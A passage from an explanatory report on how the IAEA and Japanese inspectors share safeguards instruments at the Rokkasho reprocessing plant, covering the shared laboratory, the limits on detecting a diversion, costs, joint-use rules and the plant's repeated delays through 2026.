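News that a device has failed is also sensitive, and Tolk and Zendel think this is especially true of seals. If an electronic seal stopped working at night, someone who knew could open the container before morning, and the inspectors would have no record of it.

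The IAEA has to disguise trigger signals for a similar reason. Someone who could see the signal that starts a camera might carry weak, then gradually stronger, sources past the radiation detector until the camera came on, and so learn how much material could pass without being filmed. Encrypting the signal may not be enough, because the assumed adversary can also use electromagnetic emissions from the equipment to work out when a triggered measurement is taking place. The IAEA therefore has to disguise the timing too, for instance with dummy signals.

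As another protection, the IAEA prepares the sampling plan at Rokkasho, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, so Japan's inspectors do not decide which tanks to test. This protection is incomplete because JNFL's sampling system needs the schedule well in advance. Ehinger and Johnson recommend storing very sensitive design documents at the plant under both an IAEA seal and a state seal, so that neither side can open them without the other finding out.

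Japanese staff helped to design, test and run the equipment, and none of these measures removes the knowledge they gained. The IAEA's remaining defence is to make its own evaluation of the evidence, using information the state does not control.

### The laboratory that the inspectorates share

The On-Site Laboratory is the largest shared instrument at Rokkasho. It opened in December 2004 inside JNFL's analysis building and handles only samples from the reprocessing plant. Samples from Japan's other nuclear sites go to a laboratory at Tokai, which the NMCC runs alone.

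One of its main machines is a hybrid K-edge densitometer, which measures the solution from dissolved fuel. It sends X-rays through the sample, and the energies that get through show how much uranium there is. The uranium and plutonium also give off X-rays of different energies, which show the ratio between them. The machine then calculates

plutonium concentration = uranium concentration × (plutonium ÷ uranium)

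If the solution contains 200 g of uranium per litre and 1% as much plutonium, it contains 2 g of plutonium per litre. If the uranium reading is 0.5% low, the plutonium figure will be 0.5% low for everyone who uses the machine. Mass spectrometers measure the isotopes separately by passing beams of charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more than those of heavier ones.

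The parties planned from the beginning to do much of this work together. *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* (2004), a paper from the NMCC and Japan's science ministry, describes NMCC and IAEA staff jointly measuring samples and acceptance-testing the equipment. The performance goal was a set of international target values for measurement accuracy.

Ehinger and Johnson think the laboratory has clear benefits. It produces results quickly, and they are as good as those from the IAEA's own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. It can analyse larger samples than the small dried ones that inspectors send to Austria, and there are fewer opportunities for tampering on the way. But they say each party can reach an independent result only if the laboratory has procedures to track every sample and analysis, control the measuring systems and software, and decide what data the state may have.

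These procedures would not reveal an error in a machine that both inspectorates use, but comparing results with other laboratories can. The Nuclear Regulation Authority reports that the IAEA, the NMCC and Japanese operators compare their measurement results, mainly to improve the operators' work.

Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) object in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that the IAEA has to share this laboratory with the plant's operator, which creates an opportunity for tampering. They appear to be mistaken about the sharing, since both the NMCC and the Nuclear Regulation Authority say that the NMCC and the IAEA share the laboratory, and JNFL, the operator, has its own. But the samples travel through JNFL's tubes to a room in JNFL's building, so part of the objection still applies.

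Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai (2023), in *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, explain what JNFL, their employer, would do if the shared laboratory became unavailable while the plant was running. There would be too many samples to ship elsewhere, so JNFL agreed to work with the IAEA and JSGO on analysing them in its own laboratory. The measurements used to check JNFL's declarations would then be made on the company's own premises. JNFL's laboratory was not designed for safeguards, and the company lists authenticating samples and analytical procedures among the problems to solve.

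### One set of data, two judgements

Two inspectorates can receive identical data and still judge it separately. Each has to decide whether a difference is significant, which explanations to accept and whether it needs another measurement.

This becomes harder when inspectors need an explanation, because they usually have to ask the operator. JSGO coordinates these discussions between the company, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities. Outside the plant, JSGO and the IAEA held 20 regular meetings in 2018 and exchanged more than 1,500 encrypted messages. Such close contact can clear up an innocent mistake within hours, but it can also warn the state early that the IAEA is suspicious and give a dishonest operator time to prepare an answer.

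A dispute at another Japanese plant shows that parties can agree on the data and still not settle whether plutonium is missing. According to Kuperman and colleagues, plutonium powder began sticking inside glove boxes at a mixed oxide fuel factory in Tokai soon after it opened in 1988. The operator, PNC, and Los Alamos designed a system to measure the powder without opening the boxes, but its imprecision contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994, the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. Since 15% of 69 kg is about 10 kg, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity even if most of the plutonium was in the boxes.

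The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open and measure the powder directly. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The company then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing glove boxes, and announced in November 1996 that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg. Kuperman and colleagues are critics of such plants, and PNC might describe its reluctance differently. Still, the IAEA judged independently in this case but could not settle the matter without the operator's cooperation, and more data of the same quality would not have helped.

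At Rokkasho, the inspectorates have tried to reduce measurement errors before they cause disputes. *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014) describes reviews that JNFL, the IAEA and the national system have held since 2012. Experts from all three read JNFL's quality documents, watched its staff demonstrate analyses and examined the laboratory's results, including comparisons with other laboratories, then recommended improvements.

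The IAEA gains from these reviews because better analysis by the operator reduces the errors that could hide a theft. But the reviews also involve IAEA experts in methods whose results its inspectors later have to judge. If the experts had approved a procedure with a flaw like the filtering of samples at Karlsruhe, both inspectorates might be slower to suspect it.

### What the IAEA reports about Japan

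The IAEA reaches a yearly conclusion about Japan as a whole and does not publish a separate one for Rokkasho. It bases this conclusion on its inspections, Japan's declarations and other information such as open sources. Part of the evidence comes from visits under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access so they can look for undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors made 455 such visits in Japan between November 2000 and the end of 2018.

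The most favourable result, called the broader conclusion, is that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA draws it when it has found no indication that the state has diverted declared nuclear material and no indication of undeclared material or activities. Japan first received it for 2003 and has received it for every year since.

The IAEA's latest conclusion covers 2025. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulation Authority reported that 138 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and that 75 of them, including Japan, had received the broader conclusion. For the other 63, the IAEA concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. In *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Shimizu (2026)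 welcomed the result on Japan's behalf and called the country a "model state" of safeguards. Shimizu also named the shared laboratory at Rokkasho as one of the most notable examples of Japan's cooperation.

The IAEA withholds conclusions when it cannot verify the material. In the same report, it drew no conclusion about nuclear material at sites in Iran affected by military attacks in June 2025. Japan accounts for more than 20% of the IAEA's worldwide inspection effort in person-days, according to an April 2026 presentation by the Nuclear Regulation Authority.

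The Nuclear Regulation Authority's national finding for 2025 covers the conduct of licensees, not of the state. It agrees with the IAEA's conclusion, which is reassuring, but at Rokkasho both depend partly on the same sensors.

The IAEA's "no indication" wording expresses a judgement on all the evidence, and does not mean that every plant's accounts balanced to within 8 kg. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that the Tokai reprocessing plant had, over its lifetime, measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimated amount in the fuel it received. According to Kuperman and colleagues, Japan revised the unexplained part to 59 kg a few months later, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the cut fuel tubes and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. The remaining 59 kg was more than seven significant quantities, yet the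 IAEA drew its first broader conclusion for that same year.

The IAEA has never relied on Rokkasho's instruments to track 8 tonnes of plutonium in a year, because the plant has not yet run commercially.

### Can any instruments detect a diversion on this scale?

Alan Kuperman and colleagues think the IAEA cannot reliably detect a diversion at a large reprocessing plant, whoever owns the instruments. Kuperman coordinates a nonproliferation project at the University of Texas, and Edwin Lyman is a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, which also opposes such plants, paid for a research assistant.

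For a plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with a measurement uncertainty of 1%, they put the smallest loss that accounting should reliably detect at 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities. The threshold of 3.3 standard deviations, for 95% detection and 5% false alarms, gives nearly the same figure:

3.3 × 1% × 7,500 kg ≈ 250 kg,

so they seem to have assumed slightly less plutonium than the 8 tonnes planned at Rokkasho. A thief who took only 8 kg would have little to fear from the yearly accounts. With a standard deviation of 80 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, hardly more than the 5% chance when nothing is missing.

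The IAEA knew this and, according to Kuperman and colleagues, responded by adopting a more relaxed goal based on what existing techniques could detect. They also quote Shirley Johnson, a former head of the IAEA's Rokkasho project, as acknowledging in 2006 that an uncertainty of 0.7% to 0.8% would still be far too high to detect the loss of one significant quantity. By the same formula, the detectable loss would be about 185 to 210 kg.

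More frequent accounting helps detect a sudden theft. Kuperman and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who calculated that weekly inventories could reveal the abrupt loss of one significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Rokkasho's more frequent checks therefore rely on estimates of the material in process, and Kuperman and colleagues point out that the neutron system on the glove boxes is uncertain by 6%. That percentage applies to what the boxes hold at one time, not to the year's production. If they held 50 kg, the uncertainty would be 3 kg.

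Ehinger and Johnson accept that accounting has limits, and respond with a programme to give assurance of "Operations as Declared". In addition to the cameras and gauges, the IAEA chose points around the plant where inspectors can take random samples, read operating records or arrive at short notice. Ehinger and Johnson also want JNFL to declare what its waste streams should contain, including elements such as neptunium and americium, so that an unexpected mixture would show that the plant was not being run as declared. The programme aims to detect the actions that a diversion requires, even if the missing amount is too small to show up in the accounts.

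Tank monitoring works less well where the plutonium is more concentrated. At an illustrative 2 g per litre in newly dissolved fuel, a thief would need 4,000 litres to obtain 8 kg, and the tank gauges should easily register such a transfer. After purification, at perhaps 250 g per litre, 32 litres would be enough. A thief who took this in 100 transfers would remove about a third of a litre each time, which even a gauge accurate to 0.05% could miss in a tank of 1,000 litres. Tank monitoring is therefore weakest against slow theft of purified solution, where cameras, radiation detectors and inspectors would have to detect the plutonium leaving the building.

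Nobody has published an estimate of the chance that all these measures together would catch a diversion. If the accounts had a 6% chance of revealing a theft, and two other measures had a 50% chance each, the combined chance would be

1 − (0.94 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 77%.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation is valid only if the measures fail independently. A state that knew all the instruments could look for a route that avoided several at once. The risk of collusion is therefore a bigger problem for this reply than for the accounts, which are limited mainly by measurement error.

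Kuperman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the additional measures, such as random inspections at short notice, had not yet been introduced. But according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, integrated safeguards, which make heavy use of such inspections, began at Rokkasho in 2008. By 2019 the Authority also listed short-notice checks on the plant's operational status among the measures in use.

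Their better evidence is a leak at the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in Britain. In 2005 the operator discovered that a broken pipe had leaked 83,400 litres of dissolved fuel, containing about 190 kg of plutonium, into the building. The leak had begun about nine months earlier. The operator's safeguards staff were the first to notice a discrepancy, but only after eight months, even though the company and Euratom had described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational in 2001. Rokkasho's solution monitoring should find a leak of that size much sooner if someone acts on the alarm.

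Kuperman and colleagues worry that safeguards fell short even with a cooperative state. They do not accuse Japan of bad faith, and note that the IAEA never has either. They quote the team that developed Rokkasho's system, which named "open and full cooperation between all parties" as the most important factor in its success. A state that kept answering questions and repairing instruments while it helped the operator cheat would be much harder to catch than one that stopped cooperating, which would at least give inspectors a reason to be suspicious.

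## 2009: what sharing had cost, who paid and what was disputed

The cooperation behind Rokkasho's safeguards was expensive, and two publications from late 2009 describe what it involved. In November, Tolk and Zendel set out the IAEA's conditions for sharing equipment and its partners' complaints about them. In December, Ehinger and Johnson published their lessons from the plant. All four had worked for the IAEA or closely with it. There seems to be no comparable account by JNFL or the Japanese government, so more is known about the inspectors' problems than about JNFL's.

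### Who paid

Ehinger and Johnson report that the IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL shared the funding of the safeguards project, but they give no amounts or percentages. Other governments helped through support programmes, in which a member state develops equipment for the IAEA or lends it experts. In its final stage, the project had a team of about 35, including experts from the United States, France, Germany, Britain and Japan who worked at no cost to the IAEA. At the project's request, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy developed a laser scanner. Inspectors used it to record pipes and cells in three dimensions, so that a later scan could reveal any changes.

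Besides contributing instruments, JNFL paid to cut the sheaths away from the dip tubes in the input accountability tank, built scale models of process equipment and ran simulations to plan the frequent inventory checks. Ehinger and Johnson acknowledge that inspectors can place a heavy burden on an operator by asking it to change its process, calibration procedures and schedule.

They still think the operator should pay the largest share of the costs. This seems to be advice for such plants rather than a claim that JNFL paid the most at Rokkasho, and they give no argument for it. One justification could be that the operator needs good measurements for its own accounts anyway. But inspectors then depend partly on what the company they are inspecting is willing to buy.

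In 2010, Johnson and Ehinger wrote more bluntly that the accounting and safeguards systems of a large commercial reprocessing plant cost more than the IAEA can afford, so the state and the operator have to share the burden. This differs from the claim that sharing saves money, because sharing can lower the IAEA's bill while raising the total cost.

The parties have divided the work in a similar way at the mixed oxide fuel factory next door. According to Chew and colleagues, the IAEA, JSGO and JNFL each own and maintain some of the systems and hire their own contractors. Support programmes supply experts and test equipment, which lets the IAEA spend its money elsewhere on the project. The IAEA based its first cost estimate on a start in 2012 and later had to add ten years of inflation. If construction is delayed further, it will also need money for staff and for replacing equipment and software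 that age before they are used.

### What the public figures cover

Ehinger and Johnson give no total for the shared equipment at Rokkasho, though the IAEA's budgets and JNFL's accounts may contain some of the figures. The Nuclear Regulation Authority publishes a national budget for carrying out safeguards, but does not separate Rokkasho from Japan's other nuclear sites. The table shows the ordinary part of this budget for several fiscal years, which begin in April.

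| Fiscal year | National safeguards budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.55 |
| 2020 | 3.44 |
| 2021 | 3.39 |
| 2022 | 3.78 |
| 2025 | 3.49 |
| 2026 | 3.49 |
| 2027 | 5.30 (requested) |

At 120 yen to the dollar, the 2021 budget was about $28 million.

The ordinary budget makes recent spending look flatter than it is. For fiscal 2026, the Nuclear Regulation Authority requested 4.15 billion yen and received 3.49 billion in the ordinary budget. According to the Authority's request for 2027, a supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 added 0.66 billion, bringing the total to the amount requested.

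Some of the new money is for the fuel factory, not the reprocessing plant. When the Nuclear Regulation Authority announced the supplementary budget in November 2025, it listed installing safeguards equipment specific to that factory as one of the purposes. The Authority also has a research programme on the factory's safeguards, which received 0.18 billion yen in the ordinary budget for 2026 and 0.88 billion in the supplementary one. The Authority has asked for 1.57 billion for the programme for 2027.

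The best public evidence on running costs at Rokkasho is a spending review in which the Nuclear Regulation Authority lists its safeguards contracts for fiscal 2021. Nearly all of that year's money went to the NMCC, which received 2.89 billion yen for inspections and related work and 0.43 billion for processing information. Staff cost 1.26 billion of the 2.89 billion, and analysing samples and checking records cost 0.84 billion.

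The NMCC in turn paid JNFL 132 million yen. Of this, 115 million was for checking the facilities and equipment of the shared laboratory at Rokkasho, 14 million for treating radioactive waste and 3 million for renting part of an entrance building. Another company received 63 million yen for work that included the laboratory's physical protection. Smaller contracts covered safety work, radiation control and cleaning, and 10 million yen went on taxis, mainly to take shift workers to and from the NMCC's Rokkasho office.

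The contracts whose titles mention Rokkasho total about 310 million yen, or 9% of the national spending. The true share must be much larger, because this sum leaves out NMCC staff salaries and any equipment that the list does not assign to a site. It also leaves out whatever the IAEA and JNFL spent.

A rough estimate based on person-days of inspection is higher. In 2021 the Nuclear Material Control Center's (NMCC) 2.89 billion yen paid for 2,020 person-days of inspection, or about 1.4 million yen each. At that rate, the 717 person-days of national inspection at Japan's three reprocessing facilities in 2025 would have cost about 1 billion yen. This estimate combines figures from two years and includes Tokai. It also spreads laboratory costs evenly over all inspections, although one of the NMCC's two laboratories serves only Rokkasho. Laboratories need many people, and the NMCC lists 40 chemical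 analysts and 30 qualified inspectors among a staff of 160.

Under the contract for checking the laboratory's equipment, the government was also paying JNFL, the company under inspection, to help look after the place where inspectors test its figures. If JNFL only services the ventilation and other fixtures, it is acting much like any landlord. If the contract also covers the measuring machines, the inspectorates would have to test those machines again afterwards. The Authority's description, "facilities and equipment", is too general to show whether it does.

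### Whether sharing saved money

Any comparison between sharing an instrument and buying a second one has to include maintenance as well as the purchase price. Suppose that an instrument costs 10 million yen to buy and 0.5 million a year to maintain for 20 years, or 20 million in all. Two separate instruments would cost 40 million. Suppose also that sharing requires 5 million yen of extra protection, a further security test for 2 million and an extra 0.3 million a year for supervised repairs. The shared instrument would then cost

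20 + 5 + 2 + (0.3 × 20) = 33 million yen,

which saves 7 million. But if engineers have to add the protection after installation, and it costs 15 million instead of 5 million, the total rises to 43 million. Sharing then costs 3 million more than buying two instruments.

Sharing could still save the IAEA money. If Japan paid two thirds of the 43 million, the IAEA would pay about 14 million, compared with 20 million for an instrument of its own. An inspectorate with a small budget might reasonably accept this, even though the parties together would spend more.

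These prices are invented, but adding authentication late raised costs significantly at Rokkasho. It is less clear how much of the extra cost came from sharing, because the IAEA's own unattended instruments also need seals and signed data.

Security testing raises the same problem. Unshared instruments also need it, so only the additional assessment that the IAEA requires for joint use counts as a cost of sharing. That assessment may cost little if the first one was thorough, or it may reveal a weakness that requires new hardware.

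The late changes to data formats, which Johnson and Ehinger call "a costly and frustrating experience" for all three parties, had more to do with timing than with sharing. Even with entirely separate instruments, inspectors would have needed JNFL's declarations in a form their software could read. Sharing probably made the changes harder, since more data systems had to work together.

One shared instrument needs fewer repairs than two separate ones, but if it is under seal, a technician may have to wait for an IAEA inspector before opening it. Both inspectorates lose their data until someone repairs it. Johnson and Ehinger warn that unattended equipment that needs a lot of maintenance can defeat its purpose of reducing the time inspectors spend at the plant. They want instruments that report their own faults in enough detail for technicians in Vienna to guide an inspector through the repair,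 and they want replaceable parts kept in stock at the site.

Sharing makes most sense for facilities that are expensive to duplicate. A second laboratory for plutonium samples would need its own shielded rooms, machines, analysts and guards, while sharing one mainly requires extra procedures for tracking samples and controlling access. Ehinger and Johnson write that, with a laboratory at Rokkasho, inspectors ship fewer samples to Austria, JNFL has less preparation and paperwork to do, and waste from the analyses can go back into the process. However, these savings would exist even if only one inspectorate used the laboratory, because they come from having it at the plant. Ehinger and Johnson also warn that building and operating a shared laboratory can cost a great deal, and advise the parties to agree early about who will pay.

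No one has published a comparison of the cost of the shared instruments at Rokkasho with the cost of separate ones, so the claim that sharing saved money there is unproven. There is one known case in which the parties rejected sharing because of its cost.

### The waste-drum counter

JNFL bases its declarations for drums of lightly contaminated waste from the powder line on its Waste Drum Assay System. The parties had planned to share this counter but gave up because of the cost of authenticating it. Inspectors would have had to establish that they could trust a machine that JNFL owned and that produced the figures they needed to check.

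Inspectors instead bring a gamma detector on a trolley. It was cheap because it is a standard IAEA model with adapted software. They are present during the measurement, so they don't need to protect a permanent installation and its cables around the clock.

The amount of plutonium at risk was also small. The detector should be able to detect less than 1 g in a drum, so hiding 8 kg in undetectable amounts would take more than 8,000 drums. A thief could put more plutonium into fewer drums, but inspectors would notice it in any of these they happened to choose.

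This solution takes up inspectors' time. Each drum takes about 15 minutes to measure, so one detector can measure at most 32 drums in an eight-hour day, and inspectors measure a random selection. This gives them an independent check on JNFL's reading, which a copy of that reading could not provide.

Separate equipment was therefore both cheaper and more independent in this case. The same is not true for most of the plant, because inspectors can wheel a detector up to a drum but not into a sealed cell full of radioactive acid.

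### The verdict on joint use

Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it "might have been more practical and less expensive" if the IAEA had owned and controlled the measuring and monitoring equipment. The IAEA would then have spent less on authentication. They add that a plant's physical constraints will always force the parties to share some systems.

Two other recommendations in their report are hard to reconcile. They advise the parties to consider joint use in order to share the financial burden and reduce the number of systems, but they also "highly" recommend that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent systems wherever possible. Three full sets of instruments would surely cost more to buy than one set owned by the IAEA. In the 2010 paper, Johnson and Ehinger say only that independent, solely owned systems "may be a better choice when possible".

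The IAEA can own an instrument and still share its data. It owns the gauges on the 12 most important vessels at Rokkasho, and Japan's inspectors receive the data. This way, the IAEA does not have to authenticate someone else's instrument, and the state does not need a second gauge. This may be the best way to reconcile the recommendations, although Ehinger and Johnson do not say so explicitly.

Ehinger and Johnson give no supporting figures for their verdict, which concerns a plant where most of the authentication was added late. Part of what they count against sharing may therefore have resulted from poor timing, and a plant with authentication in its original design might give a different result.

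The other weakness is that IAEA ownership would not have solved the IAEA's lack of money. If the IAEA could not afford the equipment for a large plant, somebody else would have had to pay for instruments they would not control. Japan could have given the IAEA money or equipment, but it might not have agreed to pay as much for instruments that its own inspectors and JNFL could not touch.

### The IAEA's conditions for sharing

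The rules in 2009, as Tolk and Zendel describe them, help explain why sharing was costly and sometimes unwelcome. Every joint-use arrangement needed approval from the IAEA's Deputy Director General for Safeguards, who heads the department responsible for inspections, so inspectors at a plant could not settle with the operator on their own who might open a cabinet.

Tolk and Zendel concede that the rule on seals, which keeps the other party from touching the equipment unless the IAEA is present, may cause operational problems when the equipment breaks. For example, if the counter for finished canisters failed just before JNFL wanted to move one to the store, JNFL might have to wait for an IAEA inspector to open the equipment, and also for a specialist if the inspector could not repair it.

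Software was under similar control. The IAEA had to approve and install every upgrade and security patch. If the NMCC learned of a flaw in a shared computer, it could tell the IAEA but could not fix the flaw itself. This restriction protects against a partner using an upgrade to secretly alter data, but it can also leave a known flaw unfixed for longer.

Each arrangement also needed its own vulnerability assessment and was supposed to specify how the parties would handle calibration and routine maintenance. Without such terms, the parties could end up negotiating every adjustment.

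If shared equipment did not meet all the requirements, the rules allowed the parties to agree, case by case, on additional measures to make up for the shortcoming. The random checks on JNFL's tank gauges at Rokkasho look like measures of this kind, but Tolk and Zendel do not mention the plant. This flexibility makes it possible to use old equipment but makes it hard for outsiders to know which standard a particular instrument meets.

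No public document appears to restate these rules one by one as they stand in 2026. Later evidence suggests that the IAEA has not relaxed them, though it does not confirm that each of the 2009 conditions survives in the same form. Under the IAEA's 2022 glossary, joint use still requires the agency's authorisation in each specific case. Chew and colleagues report that shared equipment at the fuel factory must meet the IAEA's requirements for joint use, and that the Deputy Director General for Safeguards leads the board that oversees the project.

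Owning shared equipment is different from controlling it, as the fuel factory shows. JSGO and JNFL own and maintain some of the shared equipment there. This need not conflict with the rule on access, since a company can repair its own detector while an IAEA inspector watches and then reseals the enclosure.

### Trust and access

Japan had some reason to ask the question that Tolk and Zendel attribute to frustrated partners, "Why don't you trust us?" It had accepted inspections for decades, paid for much of the work on Rokkasho's safeguards and received the IAEA's broader conclusion for every year since 2003. Japan's inspectors were checking the same company as the IAEA's and could reasonably have seen them as colleagues, but the rules treated the Japanese inspectors as people who might falsify the data.

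But Tolk and Zendel's reply that such trust would often let a partner alter the evidence still applies despite Japan's good record. The IAEA reached its favourable conclusions partly because it had evidence it could defend. If it stopped protecting the evidence because of those conclusions, its next conclusion would rest partly on the earlier ones.

Only the IAEA's Director General could order the agency to trust a partner this much. Such an order would be hard to confine to one country. Japan's agreement entitles it to treatment as good as that given to any other state with an equally independent and effective national system, and other governments would probably ask for the same treatment as Japan. An exception that seemed harmless at Rokkasho could weaken inspections in a country the IAEA had more reason to worry about.

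There is more room for compromise over delays. A partner can ask for faster repairs, or for readings soon after the operator has made its declaration, without seeking the power to change anything. Better fault reports, spare parts at the plant and agreed times for releasing data would meet some of these complaints without weakening the IAEA's position. The hardest cases are those in which the IAEA never intends to release the data, because the partner then helps to pay for information it will not receive.

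### Which disputes are on record

Tolk and Zendel write about partners in general and do not name Japan, so their account is not evidence that JNFL or JSGO complained about the rules. The published record for Rokkasho shows conflicting needs more often than open disputes. For example, JNFL's contracts made design changes difficult, and its system could not provide simultaneous sampling. Ehinger and Johnson do not say that any party refused to cooperate in either case.

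They say that a "strong national authority" in Japan actively influenced every aspect of the safeguards approach, but not whether this helped or hindered the IAEA. It may have done both, since a strong authority can persuade an operator to accept equipment but can also insist on its own preferences.

The IAEA was also sometimes a difficult partner. Its Rokkasho project had five different heads between 1991 and 2006, and Ehinger and Johnson admit that the agency's constant staff turnover makes continuity difficult. They warn states and operators to expect a long negotiation. Japanese engineers may have had to explain settled technical questions again to new officials, though this is an inference rather than a recorded complaint.

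Participants have also described the project as a success. In 2016 a paper by Shirley Johnson and colleagues presented it as a model for an IAEA guide on collaboration with states. Johnson had also co-written the critical verdict of 2009. The two assessments are compatible because the participants could have worked well together even if the arrangement cost too much.

The parties' positions also gave them other differing interests, though there is no sign that these led to a dispute. JNFL would benefit from quick access to readings and repairs, while the IAEA has reason to delay both. The Japanese government wants to avoid duplicate equipment, but the IAEA may want a second instrument because it provides a separate measurement. Commercial secrecy is the best documented of these tensions, though mainly from Tokai, where Ehinger and Johnson say inspectors still had trouble obtaining process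 information because the operator often regarded it as proprietary.

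## 2010 to 2026: a plant still waiting to operate and a second one designed for sharing

In December 2026 the Rokkasho plant had still not begun commercial operation. In June, JNFL's target was to complete the plant by March 2027 and start reprocessing later that year. The company had already moved the completion date 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), which quotes the governor of Aomori Prefecture as saying that completion "will definitely be delayed" again. On 8 June JNFL finished explaining its design to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, more than half a year late, and Kyodo News (2026) reported that it needed another three to four months to prepare an amended application. In July the governor called for a new schedule that JNFL was more likely to meet, according to Kyodo. On 7 September the authority told JNFL to keep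 explaining the details ahead of the amended application, and to work out how it would handle a trial run and the remaining inspections. No approval appears to have been publicly reported since then. If none has been given, JNFL has very little time to finish by March.

### Completion, operation and full throughput

JNFL uses "completion" to mean receiving the regulator's final certificate and "operation" to mean starting to shear new spent fuel. Friends of the Earth Japan (2026), a campaign group, gave these definitions in a list of questions about the plant and noted that JNFL was still discussing them with the regulator. The start of shearing matters more to inspectors because no new plutonium enters the liquid stages until then.

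Inspectors may need some of their instruments sooner. Earlier tests left highly radioactive liquid waste in the plant, and the regulator has discussed the risk of keeping it as a liquid. JNFL said in its progress report *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年7月28日時点）* (2026) that it intended to start processing solutions and liquid waste before completion rather than after. According to Friends of the Earth Japan, the regulator's chairman said the next day that there was no need to do this before completion. If JNFL goes ahead, some of the tank gauges and the detectors that measure canisters of glass waste would probably return to regular use before the equipment at the shears.

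Even on JNFL's own schedule, production would rise slowly. *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), a note by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), summarises the company's January 2026 plan. The plant would reprocess its first 70 tonnes of fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027 and reach 400 tonnes a year, half its design capacity, in fiscal 2030. The figures for 2028 below come from a table presented to Japan's Atomic Energy Commission in March 2026. The last two columns use the illustrative measurement error of 1% and the threshold of 3.3 standard deviations.

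| Period | Fuel | Plutonium | 1% error | Loss the accounts would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of fiscal 2027 | 70 tonnes | 0.6 tonnes | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| Fiscal 2028 | 170 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes | 14 kg | 46 kg |
| Fiscal 2030 | 400 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes | 32 kg | 106 kg |
| Full design capacity | 800 tonnes | about 8 tonnes | 80 kg | 264 kg |

In the first half-year, the measurement error would be smaller than one significant quantity. At full capacity it could be 13 times as large, so good early results would be a poor guide to how well the accounts would work then. A slow start also puts less strain on the rest of the system, because the operator would have fewer samples to fit into its schedule, inspectors would have fewer alarms to review, and a broken detector would miss fewer canisters. The parties will not know whether their arrangement can handle 800 tonnes a year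 until some time after 2030.

### What the long wait does to shared instruments

Inspectors still have to watch the fuel ponds and plutonium stores, so the cameras and detectors there have had years of real use. The instruments that track plutonium through the process have had much less. JNFL's test runs with spent fuel were about 96% complete in July 2024, according to company figures published by Aomori Prefecture (2024). The plant received and reprocessed no fuel between April and July of that year.

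Meanwhile the equipment has aged. The inspectors' cabinets and central server date from 2003, so any original parts would be about 24 years old when the first new fuel reaches the shears. The IAEA was upgrading the electronics of its own tank gauges by 2014, and those electronics are now about 12 years old. JNFL planned to replace the electronic hubs of the glove box detectors by 2020, but there appears to be no public confirmation that it finished on time or that the new hubs perform well.

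Instruments are in some ways easier to replace while the plant is not running, because production does not have to stop and inspectors miss no plutonium transfers while a detector is out of service. But JNFL has a lot of other work to do. Kansai Electric Power, one of the companies that rely on the plant, told Fukui Prefecture in June 2026 that JNFL could still meet its target, partly by doing several jobs at once. JNFL planned to inspect the glass furnaces and work on the pipe that discharges waste water into the sea without waiting for its emergency drills to end. JNFL's July progress report covers design approval, inspections, safety rules, construction and trial operation. It does not list replacing safeguards instruments as a separate step, although some of this work may be going on under other headings.

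Calibrations go out of date too, even if a detector works perfectly. Some of the waste counters estimate plutonium from its ratio to curium-244. Half of any amount of curium-244 decays in about 18 years, while most of the plutonium lasts far longer. If staff measured the ratio for some waste in 2006 and used it unchanged on the same waste in 2027, the curium would have fallen to

2^(−21 ÷ 18) ≈ 45%

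of its original amount. A crate with 10 g of plutonium in it would appear to contain about 4.5 g. All three parties use these counters, so comparing their figures would not reveal the mistake. It is easy to correct for the decay, but only if the people doing the calculation know when and on what material their predecessors measured the ratio. Nobody has reported such an error at Rokkasho. New test runs could also provide fresh ratios for the older fuel the plant will now process.

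This kind of knowledge is easily lost over 20 years. Someone who was 45 when the test runs began would be 66 in 2027. The IAEA's regular staff turnover adds to the problem, and Japan's nuclear industry has trouble recruiting. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (nuclear-news, 2026), a repost of a Japan Times article, says fewer people have looked for jobs in the industry since the Fukushima accident of 2011. In July 2026 Japanese ministers agreed to draw up a road map for training nuclear workers. That may help JNFL in time, but it isn't aimed at the few people who understand how the inspectors' instruments work.

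The Nuclear Regulation Authority has asked for much more money for safeguards in fiscal 2027, but it doesn't say how much of this is for instruments at the reprocessing plant. The IAEA says it has committed extra staff and money for safeguards at the factory next door.

### J-MOX and its instruments

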